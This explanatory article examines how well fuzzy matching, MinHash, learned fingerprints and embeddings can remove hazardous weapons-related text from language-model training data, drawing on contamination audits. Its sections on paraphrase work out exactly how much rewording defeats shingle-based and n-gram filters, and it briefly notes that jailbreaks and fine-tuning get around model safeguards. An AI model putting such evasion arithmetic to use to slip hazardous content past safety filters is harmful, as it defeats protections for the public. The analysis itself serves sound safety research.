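# Limits of fuzzy matching and filtering for removing hazardous knowledge from AI training data

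## What it means to remove hazardous knowledge from training data

Pretraining data filtering means deleting selected material from the text a language model first learns from, to keep the model from learning certain information. Developers use it mainly against technical material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. How well it works depends a good deal on what "removed" means, because a developer can delete one document while the same content remains in many others.

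### How knowledge gets into a model, and why some developers want it out

A language model starts as a large set of numbers, its parameters, with mostly random values. The developer gathers a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text taken mostly from the web, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, which is about 4.6 for a probability of 1 per cent and about 0.7 for 50 per cent. To lower its loss on chemistry pages, a model has to get better at chemistry. The same holds for French verbs and toxicology, and nobody chooses which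 individual facts the model retains.

Training datasets are too large to check by hand. In *Deep Ignorance*, one of the main public experiments on filtering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. EleutherAI reported in a post of the same title (2025) that its researchers and their partners had to screen over 400 million documents.

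The concern about weapons is mostly about novices. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, by Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025), addresses the danger that people with only a basic technical background could use what a model knows to develop weapons of mass destruction. In 2025 several companies strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices with biological weapons, according to a press release for the 2026 International AI Safety Report, carried by the news agency AAP as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

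The usual safeguard is to train the model, after pretraining, to refuse dangerous requests. The knowledge stays in the parameters, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusal. Another option is unlearning, which changes the trained model to remove or suppress some of its knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that capabilities are extremely hard to remove once a pretrained model has them. These problems are a reason to remove hazardous knowledge from the data before pretraining. EleutherAI argues that someone trying to build a bomb would get little help from a model with no knowledge of bomb-making, even one that never refuses a question.

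### Open-weight release

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor what users type, block answers and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and modify them, and the developer cannot apply the same controls to those copies or recall them. One way to modify the parameters is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of texts. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer (a step is one update of the parameters) consistently undid earlier safeguards meant to withstand it.

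There are still good reasons to release models this way. The University of Oxford, in *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* (2025), lists collaborative research, outside testing for flaws and a less concentrated market. Open models are also close behind closed ones. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, put the lag at less than a year. The research group Epoch AI has since measured an average lag of four months on its general capability index for the period from January 2026. In October 2026, its page *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

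A developer planning an open release has to consider what other people could modify the model to do. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI tried to answer this for its open-weight model, gpt-oss, by fine-tuning it for dangerous capability. Filtering training data is attractive for open releases because its effect, whatever its size, is in the model's parameters, so every downloaded copy has it.

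### Three meanings of "removed"

"Removed" can mean that a particular text is gone from the corpus, that every statement of the text's content is gone, or that the trained model lacks the ability the content would have given it. Developers care about this last outcome, but when they filter training data they can only delete text.

Suppose a developer wants a model that cannot explain how to make thin pancakes, and the training data includes a web page with this sentence: "Whisk 200 grams of flour with 300 millilitres of milk and two eggs, rest the batter for half an hour, then fry it thinly in butter." That page is easy to delete. A second website has copied the recipe under a new title, with an advertisement in the middle. Comparing the wording is enough to find the copy, because nearly all the words are the same and in the same order.

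A third site has a paraphrase: "For crêpes, beat a couple of eggs into 0.3 litres of milk, add a fifth of a kilo of flour, and let everything stand thirty minutes before it meets a buttered pan." A cook would make much the same pancakes from either version, yet the two sentences have no three consecutive words in common. A program that compares wording would find little evidence of a match. Recognizing the match requires working out that a fifth of a kilo is 200 grams.

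A French site has a translation: "Fouettez 200 g de farine avec 300 ml de lait et deux œufs, laissez reposer la pâte une demi-heure, puis faites-la frire en couche mince dans du beurre." It shares only the numbers 200 and 300 with the English original. To find it, the developer needs a method that works across languages and must think to apply it to the French part of the corpus.

The information in a pancake recipe can also be scattered across pages that aren't recipes. A shopping list gives 200 grams of flour for pancakes, and a forum post recommends one and a half times as much milk as flour. A diet blog counts the calories of the two eggs in a batch, a teacher's page explains why starch needs half an hour to swell in a batter, and a review praises a pan for frying thin batter in butter without sticking. To remove this information, the developer would have to delete a product review and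 a lesson about starch, along with any other pages from which a reader could fill the gaps.

Real corpora contain many such scraps. One of the web pages that Rathi and Radford used to train a filter for medical text is an article on growing vegetables in water that briefly mentions *E. coli* and salmonella. They also recall that researchers were surprised to get basic French out of the early language model GPT-2. Its training documents were in English but occasionally contained a few words of French, such as a speaker quoting a French saying. A filter that looked for French documents would have found few to delete.

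Even perfect deletion of hazardous content would not guarantee that a model lacks the related ability. A model trained on thousands of recipes for waffles and Yorkshire pudding, but none for pancakes, could probably work out a passable pancake. A user can also paste the missing recipe into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biological knowledge and found that their filtered models answered questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Conversely, a model may have every fact and still fail to put the steps in a workable order.

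The three meanings also differ in how they can be verified. A search of the corpus shows whether a given text is gone. No search can confirm that the content is gone, because nobody has a complete list of the ways people have expressed it. Researchers can test for the ability only in a trained model, which is why much of the evidence on filtering comes from models they trained from scratch, at considerable expense.

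### The tools, and how to score them

Developers have four main kinds of tool. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a text, which lets a computer find copies by comparing codes instead of whole documents. Fuzzy matching finds texts that closely resemble a reference text but are not identical to it, usually by counting the short runs of words or characters that the two share. A blocklist is a list of terms whose presence flags a document for removal or review. A classifier is a model trained to score how likely a text is to belong to the unwanted category.

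In the pancake example, fingerprints and fuzzy matching work well for finding the copied page, and the amount of rewording they tolerate can be calculated. A blocklist containing "flour", "milk" and "eggs" would also flag the English paraphrase, but it would flag supermarket price lists too and miss the French page. A good classifier might recognise all the full recipes, given suitable examples in both languages, but it would probably not flag the review of the pan.

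Recall and precision measure how well these tools work. Recall is the share of unwanted texts that a filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged texts that are unwanted. If 20 of 1,000 documents are hazardous, and a filter flags 30 documents, of which 15 are hazardous, its recall is 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent, and its precision is 15 out of 30, or 50 per cent. Removing the flagged documents leaves five hazardous ones in the corpus and discards 15 harmless ones. Researchers often combine recall and precision in the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.6 in this example.

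Most filters let the developer trade precision for recall. A classifier gives each text a score, and lowering the threshold for removal catches more hazardous text but also more harmless text. Precision can be very low when hazardous material is rare. Suppose 100 of a million documents are hazardous, and a filter catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 90 hazardous documents and 9,999 harmless ones, so its precision is below 1 per cent. A developer might accept that, since the loss is about a hundredth of the corpus. The loss matters more if the harmless documents removed are mostly good biology papers.

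Recall is calculated over documents, but the developer is concerned with content. If 100 pages carry the pancake recipe and the filter finds 99, recall is 99 per cent and the recipe is still in the corpus. If a fact appears on 20 pages and a filter with 95 per cent recall misses pages independently, the chance of catching all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. In practice, misses are unlikely to be independent, because a filter that overlooks one French page will tend to overlook the others. Only experiments can show whether a single remaining page is enough to teach a model anything.

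### Testing on stand-ins

Researchers cannot safely publish a test of weapon-making knowledge, so they check whether filtering works by testing proxy knowledge, which is less dangerous material that stands in for the hazardous kind. The most common test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25 per cent on average.

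Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard. Green is general science that a model should keep, red is material such as instructions for a weapon, and yellow is the specialist knowledge in between. Their WMDP benchmark covers the yellow level, with questions on the precursors, neighbours or components of red knowledge. The hope is that a model without yellow knowledge will also lack red knowledge. At least two experts checked every question. For biology and chemistry, two more experts judged whether each question was too sensitive to publish, and lawyers reviewed the set for compliance with US export controls.

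The group had held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive, and privately tested two models on them before and after unlearning. Each model's accuracy on these questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones. This is useful evidence that yellow-level knowledge tracks more dangerous knowledge, although it comes from two models and from questions in the same multiple-choice format.

According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge that a weapon-maker would need, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into a plan. O'Brien and colleagues similarly caution that the biology part measures factual knowledge and leaves out other skills that real misuse may require, such as interpreting images or operating software tools. They also found that some questions give away their answers by their form, which inflates scores.

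Rathi and Radford used medicine as a more distant stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They could not afford to train models large enough to show any truly dangerous ability, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. In the field's terms, medicine was the forget domain, the knowledge a filter is meant to remove, and biology belonged to the retain domain, the knowledge it is meant to leave intact. Medicine is a practical choice because medical examinations already exist, even small models learn some medicine, and separating it from biology is a fair test of a filter's precision. But medicine is all over the web, in textbooks, news and advice columns, and there is no reason to assume that weapons knowledge is spread in the same way. A result on medicine shows that filtering can remove a broad field. It is much weaker evidence that filtering can remove a small body of specialist facts,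 where a few missed documents might matter more.

### Text that serves both purposes

All of this assumes that someone can say which documents are hazardous, which is doubtful for much of biology. Text is dual-use when the same information serves legitimate and harmful work. Research on how viruses infect cells is the standard example, because vaccine designers need it and weapons designers would too. WMDP, for instance, includes questions on viral vectors, modified viruses that carry genes into cells, while acknowledging their significant benefits for gene therapy. Its unlearning method also removed the model's knowledge of introductory virology, which it was meant to preserve.

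A recent case shows how hard this judgement is. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic reported misuse of its models, some of it biological, that it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Volz (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, wrote that the company could not determine whether the research in question was legitimate, because valid inquiry of the kind that leads to vaccines can also help to engineer dangerous pathogens. Anthropic could examine what particular scientists did with its models, whereas a training-data filter can use only the text of a page, which doesn't show who will use it.

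Drawing the line between hazardous and harmless text therefore partly means deciding how much useful science to give up. Chen and colleagues call it an open question how far filtering can single out harmful information. O'Brien and colleagues set aside the question of where to draw the line and took WMDP's biology questions as their target. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company with a closed model could offer a filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to vetted users. This would not work for an open-weight release, because the vaccine researcher and everyone else download the same file.

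## What text matching can detect, worked out from its definitions

Most methods for matching text in training corpora come from deduplication, which means removing extra copies of pages so that a model does not train on the same text thousands of times. A developer who has found one hazardous document can use these methods to look for others like it. Each method defines a match precisely, so a developer can use simple arithmetic to work out much of what it will miss before running it on real data.

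### Exact copies and shared passages

The simplest fingerprints come from exact hashing. A hash function always gives the same code to the same text, so sorting the codes groups identical documents. The web contains so many identical pages that removing these duplicates eliminates most of a crawl. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cut 184.9 billion web documents to 41.4 billion this way. But an ordinary hash function gives unrelated codes to two texts that differ by a comma, so a copied recipe with a new title will not match.

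SimHash is a looser fingerprint that gives similar texts codes differing in only a few bits. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes a pipeline that applies it to about 1.4 billion paragraphs from scanned books and counts two paragraphs as duplicates if at most 5 of the 128 bits in their codes differ. To avoid comparing every pair, the pipeline cuts each code into six bands and compares only paragraphs with at least one identical band. This misses no pairs within the five-bit limit, because five differing bits can change at most five of the six bands. However, a reworded paragraph's code may differ from the original's by more than five bits.

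Another approach is to look for long passages that two documents share word for word. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, did this with a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For "banana", the order is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. Repeated passages end up next to each other, so one pass through the list finds them. They removed repeats of 50 tokens or more. In C4, a widely used web corpus, one 61-word sentence occurred 61,036 times. They point out that people rarely express the same idea in identical words unless one text derives from the other or both quote the same source. A long shared passage is therefore good evidence of copying, but two texts without one may still have the same content.

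Matching shorter runs of words catches more text. According to Lee and colleagues, OpenAI removed any example from GPT-3's training data that shared a 13-gram (13 consecutive words) with a test question. But phrases become rare well before they reach 13 words. In *Koala*, Vu, He and colleagues (2023) counted parts of the phrase "plastic bags floating in the ocean" in several corpora. In one collection of web pages, "plastic bags" occurs 39,722 times, "plastic bags floating" 34 times and the full phrase four times. Presumably many more than four of those pages discuss plastic in the sea.

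### Shingles and Jaccard similarity

Fuzzy matching counts short shared runs and does not require a long one. Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, set out the standard version in 1997 and tested it on over 30 million web pages. The method represents each text by its set of shingles, the overlapping runs of w consecutive words. With w = 4, "a rose is a rose is a rose" has three distinct shingles: "a rose is a", "rose is a rose" and "is a rose is". If A and B are the sets of shingles of two texts, their Jaccard similarity is

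J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the number of shared shingles divided by the number of distinct shingles in both texts together. Identical texts score 1 and texts with no shingle in common score 0.

The pancake sentence from earlier ("Whisk 200 grams of flour with 300 millilitres of milk and two eggs, rest the batter for half an hour, then fry it thinly in butter") has 26 words and therefore 22 five-word shingles. Replacing "eggs" with a new word changes the five shingles that contain it. The two versions then share 17 of 27 distinct shingles, so their similarity falls from 1 to 0.63. In a long document, one changed word lowers the similarity much less, but it still changes up to w shingles. Broder therefore warns that large shingles may be too sensitive to small alterations. Very short shingles can make unrelated pages look similar, because most English pages share many common words.

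### MinHash and bands

Computing the similarity of two documents is easy, but a corpus has too many pairs to compare them all. Leskovec (2025), in slides for a Stanford data mining course, calculates that a million documents make about 500 billion pairs, which would take five days to compare at a million pairs a second. Ten million documents would take more than a year. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open language model, reports that 12.7 billion documents remained after exact copies were removed.

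MinHash shortens the work by replacing each set of shingles with a short list of numbers, called its signature. A hash function assigns every shingle an effectively random number, and the program records the smallest number for each document. Two documents have the same minimum exactly when the lowest-numbered shingle in their combined set belongs to both. Every shingle in the combined set is equally likely to have the lowest number, so the chance of equal minimums is the number of shared shingles divided by the size of the combined set, which is the Jaccard similarity, J. Repeating this with k different hash functions gives a signature of k numbers, and the share of positions at which two signatures match estimates J with a standard error of √(J(1−J)/k). *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a paper on a Somali web corpus, puts this error at about 0.06 for 64 hash functions and a similarity of 0.5.

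Comparing all pairs of signatures would still take too long. Locality-sensitive hashing cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers and compares only documents that have at least one identical band. *Finding Similar Items*, a textbook chapter, derives the chance of this for two documents with Jaccard similarity s:

1. One number in the signatures matches with probability s, so all r numbers in a band match with probability s^r.
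2. A band fails to match with probability 1 − s^r.
3. All b bands fail to match with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
4. At least one band matches with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a 15-trillion-token corpus whose developers compared pages using five-word shingles and 112 hash functions, split into 14 bands of 8. For two pages with a similarity of 0.8, one band matches with probability 0.8^8, or about 0.17. All 14 bands fail to match with probability 0.83^14, or about 0.08, so the chance that at least one matches is about 0.92. That chance falls to 0.05 at a similarity of 0.5 and 0.00004 at 0.2. It is one half at a similarity of about 0.68.

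More hashing makes this transition sharper. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a setting with 450 bands of 20 hashes, or 9,000 per document, which catches 99.4 per cent of pairs at a similarity of 0.8. At 0.5, the formula gives a chance of about 0.0004 of catching a pair, over a hundred times lower than for FineWeb. The extra hashing therefore finds close copies more reliably but misses more of the loose ones.

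FineWeb's developers treated any band match as a duplicate. Others check each candidate pair further. For example, the pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) computes an edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or substitute to turn one text into the other. This check removes false matches, but it cannot recover duplicates that share no band.

### Paraphrase and translation

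Suppose an editor replaces every fifth word of a text with a word that appears nowhere in the original. Every five-word shingle in the new version then contains one of the replacements, so the two versions share no shingles. Their Jaccard similarity, s, is 0, although 80 per cent of the words are unchanged. When s is 0, the formula for bands gives 0 for any b and r, so no choice of bands will find the pair.

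Here is the pancake sentence with every fifth word replaced, starting with the first: "Beat 200 grams of flour into 300 millilitres of milk plus two eggs, rest the mixture for half an hour, finally fry it thinly in margarine." Twenty of the 26 words are unchanged and in the same places, but none of the 22 five-word shingles matches the original. The same method works for runs of any length. Replacing one word in every 13 is enough to avoid a match in a 13-gram filter, and replacing one token in every 50 is enough to avoid one in a search for shared 50-token passages.

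Lighter editing also lowers the similarity a lot. If an editor replaces a share p of the words in a long text, evenly spaced and at least five words apart, each replacement removes five of the text's five-word shingles and adds five new ones, so the similarity is (1 − 5p)/(1 + 5p). The table gives the results for FineWeb's 14 bands of 8 hashes.

| Words replaced | Words unchanged | Jaccard similarity | Chance of a match |
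|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 45 | 98% | 0.80 | 92% |
| 1 in 20 | 95% | 0.60 | 21% |
| 1 in 15 | 93% | 0.50 | 5% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 0.33 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 5 | 80% | 0 | 0 |

Evenly spaced replacements are the worst case for matching, given a fixed number of changes, but randomly placed ones also almost always prevent a match. If a fifth of the words are replaced at random, each shingle survives with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33. The similarity is then about 0.20, and the chance of a match is about 0.00003. A real paraphrase usually changes more than a fifth of the words and reorders the rest.

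A developer could loosen the settings by dividing the same 112 hashes into 28 bands of 4. This raises the chance that a pair with a similarity of 0.5 shares a band from 5 to 84 per cent. It also raises the chance at 0.2 from 0.004 to over 4 per cent, which means many more comparisons between pages that share only some stock text. Another option is to make the shingles from characters. Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, used 14 bands of 8 on runs of five characters for Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. In English text with five-letter words, each replaced word would change nine of these shingles, so replacing every fifth word would leave a similarity of about 0.54. That pair has roughly a one in ten chance of sharing a band. Even if it did, it would fail the next step, because Alrashed and Orabona accept only pairs with an estimated similarity above 0.8.

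Translation leaves even less to match. A text and its translation can share a five-word run only if all five words look the same in both languages, as in a reference, a formula or a string of names and numbers. The English pancake sentence and its French version have no five-word shingle in common. Together they contain roughly 270 distinct five-character shingles and share four, all around the figures 200 and 300, which gives a similarity of about 0.015. Sentences in languages with different scripts would usually share only the digits.

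### A passage inside a longer page

Jaccard similarity compares whole documents, so it can be low even when one document contains a word-for-word copy of the other. Suppose someone pastes a 200-word passage into a page, bringing the page to 5,000 words. The passage has 196 five-word shingles, all of which are among the page's 4,996. The similarity is 196/4,996, or about 0.04, and with 14 bands of 8 the chance of a match is below one in ten billion.

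Broder defined a second measure, containment, for such cases. The containment of A in B is |A ∩ B| / |A|, the share of A's shingles that also occur in B. For the pasted passage it is 196/196, or 1. Broder cautions that estimates of the containment of very short texts in much longer ones are error-prone, because the method keeps only a sample of shingles. If 50 to 100 sampled shingles represent the whole page, only two to four of them will come from the passage. A developer with a short list of passages can avoid this problem by storing every shingle from those passages and scanning the corpus for matches. OpenAI's 13-gram rule was a cruder version of this approach that counted a single shared run as a match.

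Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, found containment useful on a corpus of Polish texts from 1800 to 1918. After removing near-duplicates with MinHash, Kocur sampled 2,944 documents and found that 180 had at least half their shingles in the rest of the corpus. Some were the same newspaper issue under two catalogue numbers, with similarity just below the threshold. Containment still depends on literal wording. If someone rewords every fifth word of the 200-word passage before pasting it, its containment in the page falls from 1 to 0. Kocur also notes that two editions of one work, a clean transcription and a scan in older spelling, share few shingles.

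### Deduplication keeps one copy

A deduplication program that finds every copy of a page still leaves one in the corpus, because it groups matching documents into clusters and keeps one from each. FineWeb's developers kept a random member of each cluster, and Olmo 3's kept the most recent version. If a hazardous page has 1,000 copies, perfect deduplication removes 999. This makes recitation less likely, since Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about a tenth as often. But the content is still there to learn from. Some developers give widely copied text more weight. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), on a Portuguese corpus, describes optional training weights that rise with the number of copies a page had, up to a cap. Alrashed and Orabona treat a page's presence in several independent corpora as a sign of quality.

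To delete the content, a developer needs a different rule, one that removes every document matching an entry on a list of known hazardous texts. AI companies already do something like this with benchmarks. Beam's developers, for example, removed designated evaluation sets from their training data. This is practical for benchmarks because a benchmark is a finite set of questions and the developer has a copy.

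A list of hazardous texts is much harder to obtain. Someone would have to seek out the most dangerous documents, and the collection would be valuable to the people a filter is meant to hinder. The WMDP benchmark leaves out even some multiple-choice questions that were judged too sensitive to publish, and complete documents would presumably be more sensitive. Sharing fingerprints instead of the texts helps only partly, because anyone with a web crawl could fingerprint its pages and find the ones on the list. In any form, the list covers only documents its compilers know about. A classifier can generalise beyond its examples, but someone still has to collect those examples.

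### Learned fingerprints

Neural networks can make fingerprints that survive more editing than MinHash signatures do. In *RETSim*, Zhang, Vallis and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on pairs of texts, one of which was a copy of the other with characters, words and sentences inserted, deleted, substituted or swapped. The resulting tool, also called RETSim, splits a text into chunks of 512 characters and computes 256 numbers for each. Users can average these numbers across chunks to get a fingerprint of the whole document, or compare the chunks one by one.

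The group tested RETSim and MinHash on Wikipedia texts in 41 languages, after altering up to a quarter of the words and characters and up to a quarter of the sentences and paragraphs. RETSim ranked the correct original first in 97.7 per cent of cases and MinHash in 53.8 per cent. This was a hard test for MinHash, which had only ten hash functions. On a set of 100,000 scholarly articles with real near-duplicates, MinHash with 256 hash functions found 90.2 per cent of the duplicates and RETSim about 94 per cent.

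RETSim's clearest advantage over MinHash is in matching fragments. When Zhang and colleagues compared chunks of English Wikipedia articles, RETSim found matches elsewhere in the training set for 12.8 per cent of the articles, while MinHash found them for 0.5 per cent. On an ordinary processor, RETSim took 46 times as long. Its training also limits what it can match, because the group trained it to recognise text despite typos and moderate edits but did not train it on free paraphrases or translations. RETSim is multilingual in that it can match a misspelt French text to the French original, which is a different task from matching French to English.

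### Matching by meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that summarises the meaning of a text. It is computed by a neural network trained to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two such lists treated as vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The crêpe paraphrase could score highly against the pancake recipe, and so could the French version if the network had learned to place translations close together. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a paper on checking factual claims, describes a typical use. It found that MinHash missed paraphrased claims, so it also removed any claim with a cosine similarity of 0.70 or more to one already kept.

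Matching pages by embedding similarity also produces false matches. Li, Zhou and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to label pairs of web pages at different levels of cosine similarity. With the best of the four embedding models they tried, 37.5 per cent of matches were false even at similarities of 0.99 to 1. The figure was 54.5 per cent between 0.95 and 0.96, and 85 per cent between 0.90 and 0.92. They lowered these rates, to 28 per cent in the highest similarity range and 44 per cent in the lowest, by deleting a page only on the combined evidence of several matches. A threshold chosen for one embedding model does not carry over to another, because the same score can mean quite different degrees of similarity.

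Li, Zhou and colleagues also warn that specialised technical documents tend to get high similarity scores with each other because they use the same terminology. A dangerous virology paper shares its vocabulary with hundreds of useful ones, so a threshold loose enough to catch its paraphrases is likely to catch many harmless papers too.

Embeddings mostly capture what a text is about, and two texts on one topic can have different content. "Rest the batter for half an hour" and "never rest the batter" would probably get similar embeddings. Li, Zhou and colleagues found redundant pages that included tax calculators for different jurisdictions, built from one template with different rates. A company thinning out its corpus may accept losing most of these, but the rate is the one fact a reader would want from each page. The other main kind of redundancy they found was the same web page saved at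 different times. Both kinds are close copies that fell just short of the MinHash threshold, so the study is weak evidence on how well embeddings find loose paraphrases.

The opposite error occurs when a page has the same content but a different topic. If a 200-word passage is pasted into a 5,000-word page, the page's embedding mainly reflects the other 4,800 words, unless the developer splits the page into chunks. Splitting does not help when facts are scattered over unrelated pages. The pan review from the pancake example would have an embedding close to those of other pan reviews, so a search for pages similar to the recipe would probably miss it.

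## Audits of training corpora for reworded and translated copies

From the arithmetic of fuzzy matching, one can predict that it will miss heavily reworded copies, but not how many such copies a real corpus contains. The best measurements come from audits that search training data for leaked benchmark questions. Developers use benchmarks to compare models, and a model that has already seen the questions can score well from memory, a problem called contamination. Benchmarks are public, so an auditor knows the exact wording of every question, and a few developers have released their training corpora for anyone to search.

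*Infini-gram mini* (2025), a paper on exact search in very large corpora, lists four ways that benchmark questions leak into training data: some benchmarks take their questions from the web, other quizzes reuse benchmark questions, blogs and papers quote them as examples, and some questions happen to coincide with an online source. Developers usually guard against leaks by matching text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models, describes a scan for runs of eight tokens that a training document shares with a benchmark question. The models' developers accept that the scan will miss paraphrased or translated questions.

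Some of these audits' findings apply to hazardous text. A matching program compares wording whatever the subject, so if it misses a reworded programming exercise, it will also miss a laboratory protocol reworded to the same degree. The number of reworded copies can't be carried over in the same way, because it depends on how often people restate a given kind of text. The audits also test matching under favourable conditions, because they look for copies of known texts, and nobody has a complete list of hazardous texts to match against.

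### Rephrased test questions

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, used a language model to reword benchmark questions until a matching program no longer detected them. In one arithmetic problem, ducks that "lay 16 eggs per day" became ducks that "produce 16 eggs each day". The group then tested several detection methods on questions from three subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Matching on 10-grams had F1 scores of 0.82 to 1 for verbatim copies, but 0 for every set of rephrased questions or Chinese translations. The zeros for rephrased questions are partly a result of the rewording procedure, which rejected versions that matching could detect.

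Embeddings did better but were inconsistent. One embedding model scored at least 0.8 on the English rewordings but less than 0.2 on the Chinese translations. A multilingual model detected the translations but scored only 0.11 on reworded questions about US history. The most reliable method used embeddings to shortlist pairs and GPT-4 to judge whether each pair was the same question. It scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on reworded and translated questions.

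Copies that filters miss can greatly raise a model's test scores. After Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on reworded MMLU questions, its accuracy on the originals rose from 54.8 to 85.9 per cent. The training involved an extreme amount of repetition, with 16 passes through the questions.

### The Olmo 3 audit

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for reworded questions that had entered a corpus by accident. They searched about 260 GB of training data for the open model Olmo 3, including a 1 per cent sample of its pretraining data and all of its post-training data. Post-training data consists of smaller sets of examples that teach a pretrained model to follow instructions and solve problems.

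They computed embeddings for the whole 260 GB and ranked the texts by cosine similarity to each benchmark question. From the top 0.1 per cent, they took up to 100 candidates per question in each of five datasets. The language model Gemini 3 Flash judged every pair of question and candidate, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs that Flash had accepted.

The group counted a training text as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve its problem would be enough to solve the test question. This definition covers more than paraphrases. For example, one test question asks for a program that decides whether two lists have an element in common. A problem that asks for a list of all the common elements counts as its duplicate, because anyone who can solve that problem can also answer the test question.

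By this definition, the corpus contained duplicates of every question in MBPP, a set of beginners' Python exercises, and of 76 per cent of the problems in CodeForces, a set from programming competitions. To check the judge, the group labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge accepted at least 96 per cent of the pairs that stated the same task, but it missed 30.4 per cent of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5 per cent of the MBPP pairs in which the test question was a special case of the training problem. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5 per cent of non-duplicates.

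Spiesberger and colleagues describe their prevalence figures as lower bounds because the judge missed more duplicates than it wrongly accepted. This reasoning is weaker for the 100 per cent figure. With a 5 per cent error rate and independent errors, a judge would accept at least one of 100 unrelated candidates more than 99 per cent of the time. The recheck must have removed some of these errors, but the group gives no error rate for it. Other results are more convincing. About 90 per cent of MBPP questions had a duplicate as their closest match, and 40 per cent of the MBPP candidates from the top 0.1 per cent were duplicates, far more than the error rate could produce. For CodeForces, only 28 per cent of problems had a duplicate as their closest match, so the 76 per cent figure depends on duplicates found further down the ranking. But the judge accepted none of the unrelated CodeForces pairs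 in the hand-labelled set.

The group then ran developers' matching methods and some standard alternatives on the confirmed pairs. The table shows the share of pairs that each method removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pipeline for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| GPT-4's rule (a shared run of 50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's rule (a shared 13-gram) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
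| Olmo 3's own pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| MinHash at a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, with 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Detection of copied code | not run | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings | not run | 0.20% |
| All methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

With 1,150 confirmed CodeForces pairs, the 0.09 per cent for MinHash is a single pair.

These figures make text matching look worse than it is, for two reasons. First, Olmo 3's developers had already run their own filter, so some of the easy matches were probably gone. Second, most of the duplicates do not restate the test question. When the group sorted the pairs by type, 63 per cent of the CodeForces pairs and 43 per cent of the MBPP pairs were different problems with the same algorithm, which no text matcher would be expected to link. Only 27 per cent and 30 per cent, respectively, stated the same problem, whether nearly word for word,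 in a paraphrase or in another human or programming language. Even if every pair the methods removed was a restatement, the methods combined would have caught about 40 per cent of the restated CodeForces problems and 2 per cent of the restated MBPP exercises.

Matching also fails if nobody runs it against the right list. The audit found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5 per cent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's post-training data. Any method in the table that looks for long runs of shared text should have caught these copies. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed the error.

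Embedding the 260 GB took about two days on eight H100 processors, or roughly 380 processor-hours. Nearly all of that text was the 1 per cent sample, so embedding the full pretraining corpus would take around 38,000 processor-hours, and judging the candidate duplicates would add to that. The group could not afford this, but a large AI company could. Embeddings alone would not identify duplicates reliably, since even among pairs with similarities above 0.8, only 60 to 85 per cent were duplicates.

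### What models gained from the duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether a model learns from semantic duplicates by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark. They made these duplicates themselves for MBPP, ZebraLogic and MuSR, a set of murder mysteries in which the model has to name the culprit. As a control, they fine-tuned it on the non-duplicate texts in the corpus with the most similar embeddings. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the two kinds of copy, it covers the half of the questions that had copies in the training set.

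| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies | Semantic duplicates | Merely similar texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 85.7 to 87.5 | 65.3 to 68.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 28.0 to 39.2 | 22.9 |
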